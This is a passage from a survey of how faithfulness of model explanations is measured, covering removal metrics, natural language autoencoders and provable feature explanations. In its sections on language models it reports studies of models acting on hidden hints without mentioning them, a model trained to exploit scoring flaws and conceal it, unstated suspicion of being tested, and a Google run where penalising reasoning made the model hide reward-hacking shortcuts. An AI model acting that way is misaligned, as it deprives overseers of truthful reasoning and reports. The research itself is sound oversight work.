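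Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give a starker case in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They ranked four explanations of why a network had given a positive label to one sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Word omission (deleting each word in turn) came first and LIME last on sufficiency, but the two swapped places on a metric based on the share of words one must delete to change the label.

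Chan and colleagues then measured how often each of six metrics gives a real explanation a better score than random numbers. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, at 74% to 77% on average. A metric that deletes only the top word scored about 10% or less, mainly because removing one word rarely changes the label, so the two explanations usually tie. They recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. That is reasonable, but beating random numbers is a weak test, and these are the same two metrics that gave opposite results for a and b.

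Measuring faithfulness on images involves further choices, such as which pixels to replace first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on one image classifier. As Dembinsky and colleagues later did, they replaced the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in another, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. The two runs produced opposite rankings. The edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, was among the best when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, because it marks large flat patches of colour as irrelevant and replacing those removes little information from a picture.

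The replacement colour mattered too. When the researchers replaced the most relevant pixels first, one method led with the average colour and another with random colours. Rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's good average is therefore weak evidence about its explanation of any single image. Tomsett and colleagues caution that they studied one model and have shown only that such metrics can be unreliable.

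Explanations in ordinary sentences have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to four language models' explanations on a set of commonsense questions. The metrics gave different verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these metrics depend on how a model responds to inputs with parts removed. A review with half its words missing, or a photograph with scattered grey pixels, is unlike anything in the model's training data. The usual objection is that when confidence drops, nobody can tell whether it dropped because the model relied on the deleted information or because the input was unusual.

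Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. For a given trained model, it is clear that replacing the features caused the output to change. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on the model's random initialization and on design choices, and so does any score calculated from it.

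In their extreme example, a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator "removes" a word by replacing it with a blank symbol. The blank was never in the word list, so the network learned nothing about it from the data. Yet every importance score is measured against the network's output for that blank.

Their remedy is to include damaged inputs in training. Each example appears twice with the same label, once whole and once with at least half of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and the models handled missing words much better. This is a good solution for a developer who can retrain the model, but an auditor judging a model already in use can't apply it, because the explanation would describe the retrained model instead.

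Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far benchmark scores can be manipulated when they depend on damaged inputs. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text is whole, consists only of highlighted words, or has lost its highlighted words. A wrapper around the original model passes whole texts to it, but sets the confidence in the original label to 1 for highlighted words alone and to 0 for texts without them.

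On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for whole reviews. Words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it. Hsia and colleagues conclude that these metrics aren't fit to guide research. The inflated scores correctly describe the wrapped model, which does lose confidence when the highlighted words are missing. But they give no information about how it handles whole reviews, and someone who sees only the score can't tell that it has this limit.

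Other flaws are easier to repair. Removal metrics can penalise one attribution method because its scores lead to more information being removed from the input than another method's do. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected information loss to make the comparison fairer.

### Three choices that turn faithfulness into a test

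Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of what these metrics have in common. On their view, an evaluator fixes a test of faithfulness by making three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They write this as

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation and ν is the set of comparisons with their probabilities. Each comparison ω supplies an altered input x′. The rule ℓ turns the model's scores at x and x′ into an assessment of the explanation, and A combines the assessments into one number, with higher meaning more faithful.

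Infidelity fits this form. The comparisons are the altered inputs x′ = x − I, where the evaluator draws the changes I at random. The explanation predicts that the score will change by φᵀ(x − x′), so the assessment is −(s(x) − s(x′) − φᵀ(x − x′))², which is highest when the prediction is right. A takes the mean of these assessments, which gives infidelity with its sign reversed and ranks explanations in the same order.

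Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each need only one comparison. For sufficiency, x′ is the rationale alone, and the response is favourable if the score stays high. For comprehensiveness, x′ is the input without the rationale, and the response is favourable if the score drops. Shanklin and colleagues put eight published metrics into this form. Their rules prevent an evaluator from choosing comparisons by looking at the model's outputs, and require the explanation to affect either the comparisons or the assessment.

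Shanklin and colleagues then consider why the metrics differ. Researchers might disagree about what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They might agree on what to measure but measure it imperfectly. Or they might share one general requirement and fill in its details differently, which is the view Shanklin and colleagues defend. All eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means. Each metric can be calculated exactly as defined, so the differences aren't errors in estimating a common quantity.

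A further argument doesn't depend on the eight metrics. Only a claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and a rationale or a list of scores doesn't contain one. A list of scores could be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a way to pick out the top few. Only the explanation's purpose determines which, so the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete until someone adds that purpose. Faithfulness can therefore be described as a single relation between explanation and model that its definition does not fully specify.

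This second argument is the stronger one, and the choice between a and b is a simple example of it. The argument from the eight metrics is partly circular, because the form admits only tests that use the model's outputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention, as an example of a rival idea of faithfulness, the view that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal calculation runs through it. Their eight metrics can't rule out this view. They limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales.

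### Unreliable metrics or unfinished claims

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, drew a harsher conclusion from the disagreement. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, so anyone can see which pixels it tested for a given image. They highlighted those pixels and weighted them by impurity, a measure the training algorithm uses to choose the tests. They treated this explanation as perfect and argued that any sound metric must give it a perfect score.

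None of the four metrics averaged a perfect score. On black backgrounds, two correlation-based metrics averaged 0.79 and 0.78 out of 1, and one that replaces regions of the image averaged 0.22. Infidelity, for which 0 is perfect, averaged 6.0. On textured backgrounds, where blacking out pixels produces stranger images, the correl
ation-based metrics fell to 0.30 and 0.49 and infidelity rose to about 86 million. The researchers concluded that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

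The experiment doesn't support such a broad verdict. The highlighted pixels accurately record the tests the tree ran, but the metrics measure whether altering those pixels changes the output in line with their weights. A tree can test a pixel and arrive at the same output whichever way the test goes. Impurity weights also aren't in units of output, which alone can make infidelity enormous. The region metric is an average fall in output, so its best possible value depends on how far the output can fall and need not be 1. That metric also barely moved between the two experiments, from 0.22 to 0.23, though Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that all four metrics got much worse. Their experiment shows that an explanation can be perfect under one specification and fail under others, as Shanklin and colleagues would expect.

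When metrics test different claims, it is therefore better to choose a specification for each use. A developer who plans to remove a suspicious feature needs to know what the model does without it, so the relevant test is comprehensiveness, and the answer in the three-feature example is b. An editor who will see only the highlighted part of a long document needs to know whether that part is enough to produce the output, so the relevant test is sufficiency, and the answer is a. Shanklin and colleagues work through a legal case, the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they reject.

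But a test is unreliable when its results change with a detail that no purpose settles. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, which method came first depended on whether the evaluator painted over pixels with an average colour or with random ones, a choice nobody has a reason to care about. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement may be part of the claim in some settings and measurement error in others. When it is only a detail, an evaluator should repeat the test with several replacements and report a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

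Even a well-chosen test evaluates only a particular combination of method, model and task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) applies this point to the test in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. If a saliency map barely changes, the structure of that network may be enough to produce a convincing map on that task, and the method may still be sensitive to the weights in other networks or tasks.

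A company that can choose its own metric could calculate eight scores and publish only the best, so it should choose the metric and explain why before it sees the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting attributions, recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. That makes selective reporting harder, as long as each score is reported with the claim it tests. Averaging the scores would lose this information, because a feature that is sufficient but not necessary could get the same average as one that is necessary but not sufficient.

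## Explanations that language models write in words

Readers have to interpret a highlighted word or a list of scores, but an explanation in sentences seems to need no interpretation. A language model learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, and developers usually then train it to give answers that people prefer. Both kinds of training favour explanations that read well, and neither involves comparing an explanation with the calculation that produced the answer. The explanation will usually sound plausible whether or not it is true, so a reader who finds it convincing has learned little about the model.

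In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes free-text explanations, which give reasons for an answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before it answers. Researchers have also begun to generate text from a model's internal numbers, partly to find what the model's own explanations omit.

### A model's account of its own answer

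Written reasoning has an advantage over an explanation that follows the answer because the model can draw on the reasoning when it answers. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. It also describes experiments in which models acted on a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

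An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the written steps, and on an easy question it might well have the answer before it starts writing. The hint test gives stronger evidence against the explanation, because the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by the researchers' company, Anthropic. When they asked it for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a formula rewarding even numbers to its instructions, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. Still, removing the formula and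 asking again is a clear test of what caused the even numbers, unlike reading the model's text.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell these reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

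### How a natural language autoencoder works

As a language model processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder turns one of these lists into English and then tries to recover the list from the English. It works in four steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and researchers record its activation h for one word at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
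2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where a word would normally go, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a few short passages of text, z.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

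The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A system that always guessed the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The systems for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

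The formula doesn't require z to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore started by having Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and guess what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each piece. They then trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on those guesses. The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer first learned to imitate Claude's guesses, and a further penalty keeps it close to the resulting style.

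The text might still have carried a hidden code that only the reconstructor could read. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

### What the developers claim

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and presents the method as one that "does speak for itself". The technical paper more cautiously recommends the descriptions as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then check in other ways.

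One of those hypotheses led researchers to a real fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the other language well before the model wrote in it, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The faulty data existed regardless of what the verbalizer wrote, so finding it is good evidence that the descriptions were useful.

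Anthropic also claims that the method can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The method's descriptions mentioned evaluation for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its scoring system and to hide that it did so. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

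Anthropic acknowledges that descriptions can be wrong, and its researchers read them for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

### Reconstruction without truth

A successful reconstruction shows that the description gives this particular reconstructor enough information to approximate the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether the description must also be true. The experimenters trained two systems on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about what the activations represented, and the other from descriptions that Claude was told to make entirely false. After training, the first system scored 0.70 and the second scored 0.68, although 99.3% of the second system's claims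 were false.

The ordinary system's descriptions weren't very accurate either. Training on reconstruction reduced the share of its claims that were true of the text from 21% to 7.6%. For Anthropic's much larger system for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true, but its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. Scores for different models are only roughly comparable, but here the system with the higher score produced the less accurate descriptions.

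Much of this may be due to a few true words in the explanations. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and a system trained only on the passage about those last words scored 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a small dataset, so scores could match the truth of explanations more closely in other settings.

Those errors are about the text the model was reading, so anyone with the text can catch them. Šekrst and Geld are more worried about claims about what the model is doing. Their paper takes its title from the argument that the descriptions identify a state without explaining it. Their example is a description of a state that becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state, and may be all the reconstructor needs. Someone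 could delete the explanation about softening bad news, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the edit changed the reconstructed numbers.

They demand a check that is independent of the explanation, meaning one that could refute it and that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. Their model is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first represents Texas and then uses this to reach Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas representation and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. (They located the representation with a replacement network, a simpler stand-in for the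 model, but the answer came from the model itself.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran such tests. In the odd-number example, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way. They are right that the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but the edit could have failed to change the answers, so its success supports the description to some extent.

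Their objection is strongest for suspicion of being tested. When the developers made prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned evaluation less often, as expected, but a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would behave in the same way. Šekrst and Geld also say that descriptions of hidden goals and deception often cannot be verified at all, which seems too pessimistic. Nobody can observe the belief directly, but the rival descriptions lead to different predictions. If a request looks artificial but the model has good reason to think it is genuine, a detector of artificial prompts should activate and a belief about testing should not.

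Šekrst and Geld propose printing the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, then editing the explanatory part. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support that part, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can use the difference to alter the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They would also report how often the checkable claims are false, as a warning about the claims that cannot be checked. They have not yet tried the procedure.

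### Testing text one claim at a time

A paragraph can contain both true and false statements, so a single faithfulness score for all of it is of limited use. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, splits reports into single claims and tests each one separately. The reports explain a model that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Patients have often not had some of the costly tests that such a model uses, and a doctor may want to know whether ordering one would change the prediction.

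Kamalov used data from 307 people who had taken every test, then hid results from different combinations of four tests: a structural brain scan (MRI), a scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test. This gave 16 patterns, including one with nothing hidden. The model made a prediction from the remaining data, using one of five methods to handle the gaps, and an attribution method scored each source of information. Four language models then turned the scores into reports for doctors. There were 51,200 reports in total, covering 40 patients, 16 patterns, five methods for missing data, four kinds of instruction and four language models.

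A program extracted claims such as "An amyloid scan would not change this assessment." To test that claim, Kamalov restored the real scan result and ran the prediction again. The claim counted as false if the predicted probability changed by at least 0.10, such as from 0.40 to 0.55. This is a full specification test because the threshold is stated and the claim could pass or fail.

The four kinds of instructions differed in how much they constrained the report. The first did not mention any missing tests, the second named them, and the third supplied a template. The fourth added a checker that sent false claims back for revision up to three times. Three of the four language models were small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

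| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged, open-weight models | Missing tests acknowledged, Claude | Correct claims about a missing test's value, open-weight models | Correct claims about a missing test's value, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told what was missing | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Template and checker | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

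Naming the missing tests made the open-weight models much better at acknowledging them and cut the rate at which they cited missing tests as evidence by a factor of about twenty. It did not improve their claims about what a missing test would add. Across all such claims, restoring the test changed the prediction only 26% of the time, so always claiming "no change" would have been right about 74% of the time. The open-weight models were right less often than that, even with the checker.

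Claude's 99.9% mostly shows that it can correct a claim after being given the answer, because the checker knew the hidden results and told Claude which claims were wrong. A clinic can't run this check on a patient who has never had the scan. Kamalov could not measure these claims for 60 patients whose tests really were missing, because there were no hidden results to restore.

Some errors arose before a language model wrote anything. When a patient has no scan, the prognostic model may fill in an average value, and the attribution method then attributes part of the prediction to that value. Missing tests received 12% to 23% of the total attribution on average, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing. A language model might then write that an amyloid scan is unlikely to matter because its contribution is small, even though that contribution came from the filled-in value. This explanation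 sounds sensible and agrees with the scores, but it gives no good reason to skip the scan.

Kamalov used a weaker test for claims about direction, such as "Her memory score raises the risk", comparing them with the sign of the attribution score without changing the input. The automatic checker also missed most of these claims, so it left them untested. In a sample of reports where it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction. According to that judge, 86% to 88% of the open-weight models' direction claims were correct under every kind of instruction, and checking made no clear difference. The share of reports with at least one such error fell from 57% to 42%, but only because the checked reports were shorter and made fewer claims.

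### A penalty on written reasoning

A checker that returns false claims acts on a report about another model. Training pressure on a model's own reasoning can have a very different effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

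Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that the run was small and not part of any released model. The 61% is the fall in how often words about such shortcuts appeared in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If that means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

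Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and it gets the same text-based score either way. Similarly, training Dembinsky and colleagues' image classifiers to produce sensible-looking saliency maps changed the maps more than the classifiers. Google cites the language model episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

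It is still acceptable to correct explanations. When Kamalov's checker sends back a false sentence about a scan, the prognostic model is unchanged and anyone can still test it. Written reasoning, however, is evidence about the model being trained, and penalising how it looks makes that evidence worse. A developer can instead penalise shortcuts found in the finished solutions, then use the unpenalised reasoning to see how often it mentions them.

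## Explanations of single predictions that can be proved

Kamalov's checker tested a claim about a missing scan by restoring one result and rerunning the model, which settles the claim for one patient record. For some models, a program can prove a claim about a whole set of inputs, called the claim's declared domain, even when there are too many to run individually. The usual claim is that a few features of an input are enough to guarantee the output.

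### Features that guarantee an output

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give the standard definition. Let v be the values of one person's features, and let τ(v) = c be the model's output for that person. An abductive explanation is a set of features X that makes this statement true:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then τ(x) = c

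Removing any feature from the set X must also make the statement false. This is stronger than requiring a good sufficiency score, which depends on what the model does with a single shortened input.

The deletion algorithm finds such a set:

1. Fix every feature at the person's value. Only one input matches, so the output can't change.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Use a solver to look for an input that agrees with all the features still fixed but gets a different output.
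4. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If one exists, fix the feature again and keep it.
5. Move on to the next feature. Once every feature has had a turn, the ones still fixed are the explanation.

A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical or numerical conditions, or proves that there are none. Someone first has to translate the model into such conditions. At each step the list consists of xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature still fixed, and τ(x) ≠ c. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample that anyone can run through the model.

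The program needs to test each feature only once. If the output can change when a feature is freed while many others are fixed, it can also change when fewer of them are fixed, so a feature that the program keeps early cannot be removed later.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if she has a guarantor. One applicant has a high income, no past default and no guarantor, so the bank approves her loan.

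| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No default, no guarantor | Yes, with a low income | Keep |
| Past default | High income, no guarantor | Yes, with a past default | Keep |
| Guarantor | High income, no default | No | Free |

The explanation is that she has a high income and no past default. The algorithm would return the same answer in any order.

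If the applicant also has a guarantor, her explanation depends on the order in which the program frees the features. If it frees income first, the solver finds no case in which she is refused, because the guarantor is still fixed. The program can free her default record for the same reason, which leaves only the guarantor, so she is told "you have a guarantor". If it frees the guarantor first, her income and clean record still guarantee approval, so the guarantor stays free and the program has to keep the other two. She is then told "you have a high income and no past default".

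Both explanations are correct. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation minimal if it has no superfluous feature and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Both of her explanations are minimal, but only the one that names the guarantor is minimum. The shorter explanation isn't always more useful. If her guarantor is thinking of withdrawing, she needs to know that her income and record are enough without him. A proof can't determine which explanation to give her, because that depends on what she wants to know.

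A program can also list all the abductive explanations by using contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change could alter the decision. For the applicant with a guarantor, one such set is guarantor and income, and the other is guarantor and default record. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive one, and existing programs use this to work out each list from the other.

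### Combinations that never occur

The definition covers every combination of values, including impossible ones. Suppose high earners never default. For the applicant without a guarantor, the program kept the default record in the explanation only because of an imaginary person with a high income and a past default. A loan officer who knew that no such person existed would consider "high income" a complete explanation and the proved one needlessly long.

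Yu and colleagues deal with this by adding background knowledge, written φ, to the definition:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X and φ(x) holds, then τ(x) = c

The solver now has to find a counterexample that also obeys φ. If φ is the rule that high earners never default, the imaginary high earner with a default is no longer a valid counterexample. The default record can then be left free to vary, and income alone is the explanation.

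To find such rules, Yu and colleagues wrote a program that searches the training data for short if-then rules without exceptions. In census records, for example, it can learn that anyone listed as a husband is married. On held-out test data, the rules were about 99% accurate on average. The researchers then compared the average number of features in the smallest explanations with and without the rules. They did this for decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees (many small trees whose outputs add up) and binarised neural networks (networks restricted to two-valued weights and signals).

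| Data | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Background knowledge makes contrastive explanations longer. For example, a model predicts that a separated man listed as "not in family" earns under $50,000. Without background knowledge, the explanation is that changing his marital status to "married" would reverse the prediction. But every man in the sample who is "not in family" is separated, so his relationship entry would have to change too. The shorter explanation describes a person who could not exist, which is a serious fault if a reader might take it as advice.

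A shorter abductive explanation is only as reliable as the rules behind it. If "high income" guarantees a loan only because of a rule that high earners never default, the bank could still refuse a high earner with a past default. A rule that holds throughout the data can fail outside it, and the program learned nearly 2,000 rules per dataset. Yu and colleagues therefore added a step that lists the rules each explanation relied on, so that a person can reject the explanation if a rule looks wrong. This is a sensible way to combine proof with intuition, because the solver checks the deduction and someone who knows about lending judges whether high earners really never default.

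The same definition can test faster tools that offer no proof. Yu and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and Anchor, which samples inputs to find a few conditions that nearly always preserve the output. For LIME and SHAP, they took the features whose scores supported the decision and checked whether those features guaranteed it. On binarised networks, 8% of LIME's explanations passed, compared with 59% of SHAP's and 7% of Anchor's. When the check applied the background rules, the figures rose to 48%, 95% and 70%, which means that many explanations had failed only on inputs that the rules exclude.

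Some of the remaining failures are not mistakes by the tools, because LIME and SHAP scores aren't meant to show that any group of features is sufficient. Passing can also be easy, since an explanation that names every feature always passes. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools included unnecessary features.

### Reading the answer off a decision tree

The path through a decision tree can include facts that aren't needed for the output. This is true even of a small tree, which many people regard as its own explanation because anyone can follow its paths. Suppose the bank writes its rule as a tree that first tests income. If income is high, the tree tests for a past default, and if there is one, it tests for a guarantor. An applicant with a high income, a past default and a guarantor gets a loan, and her path includes all three facts, although having a guarantor is enough for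 approval. A reader of the path might even conclude that the default helped.

*No silver bullet* (2023) reports that this redundancy has no limit, since for any number of features there are trees with a path that tests all of them even though one guarantees the output. It also gives a real tree, trained on tic-tac-toe positions, in which one path tests five features although two of them are enough to guarantee the output. A reader can confirm this by trying all eight combinations of the other three, but few people would notice it by looking at the tree.

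The path is still an accurate record of the tests the tree ran, and together those tests guarantee the output. Its only fault is that it doesn't show which features were needed, and the highlighted pixels in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' trees have a similar fault.

In a decision list, the condition of the rule that produced a prediction can be an incorrect explanation of it. In one of the article's examples, the input is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and the model outputs 0 because of a rule that applies when x₂, x₄ and x₆ are all 1. That condition does not guarantee the output, because if x₁ and x₃ both change to 1, an earlier rule applies and the output becomes 1. The correct explanation is x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, which adds x₃ to the rule's condition and drops x₂.

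*No silver bullet* concludes that even "interpretable" models need a program to explain them, and conjectures that no manual method could avoid redundancy in every decision list. Its experiments measure redundancy in trained models, so they don't test its claims about what readers can do by hand. Simple models still have a large advantage because a program can explain them quickly. For decision trees, the time needed grows only polynomially with tree size. Decision lists are hard to explain in theory, but Yu and colleagues' program needed one or two milliseconds per explanation, compared with almost four seconds for LIME. For their binarised networks, it needed less than a fifth of a second.

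### The cost for neural networks

Provable explanations are much harder to compute for larger neural networks. Each solver query is an NP-complete problem, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The deletion algorithm makes one query per feature, so a picture with 1,024 pixels can require 1,024 queries. Finding a minimum explanation can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features.

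One way to reduce the computation is to choose a network whose structure makes proofs easier. In a neural additive model, a small separate network handles each feature, and the output is the sum β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each feature's effect on the total can be worked out separately. Suppose an applicant is 10 points above the threshold for approval, and changes in four features could lower her score by at most 9, 4, 3 and 2 points. Freeing the three less harmful features lowers her score by at most 9 points, so only one feature has to stay fixed. If the program frees the most harmful feature first, it can't free any of the others, and three stay fixed.

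Their program ranks the features in this way and then uses a binary search to find how many it can free. The result is always a minimum explanation. On two sets of credit data, these explanations averaged 3.8 and 5.6 features and took about 133 and 318 seconds. Ordinary deletion in alphabetical order kept 12.4 and 15.6 features, but it was faster on the second dataset, at 146 seconds.

The researchers also replaced each proof with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took five to seven seconds and gave even shorter explanations, but only 31% and 25% of them guaranteed the output, because the samples missed narrow dips in the curves. People usually interpret these models by plotting sampled points, and anyone who plotted these points would have missed the dips too.

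### Smaller domains for images

Researchers working on image networks usually make the queries easier by shrinking the declared domain, so that pixels outside the explanation can change by only a small amount, ε. This makes the claim much weaker. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) sets ε to 0.01 for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and to 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is too small for the file to record. A proof over that domain shows which pixels have to stay exactly as they are while the rest shift imperceptibly, but not that the network would give the same answer if the other pixels held a different background.

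A user can also narrow the claim to one kind of error. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a Stop sign for a 60 kph sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "No Passing". Their method finds the pixels most likely to cause an error the user names, and proves that changing those pixels by up to ε won't cause it if all the others stay fixed. Their explanation shows the pixels that may change, whereas an abductive explanation shows the ones that stay fixed.

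### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan and colleagues' 2025 method speeds up the queries by running them on a smaller network. The method merges units that behave alike and replaces each exact output with a range certain to contain the original network's output. If the range for the predicted class lies entirely above those for all other classes, the prediction can't change in the original network either.

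They illustrate the idea with a simplified network that has three inputs and two classes. With all inputs fixed, class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. When the first input varies between 0 and 1, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so fixing the second and third inputs is enough to guarantee the prediction. In the merged network the ranges are wider, at 12 to 28 and 31 to 59, but they still don't overlap, so checking that network proves the same result with less computation.

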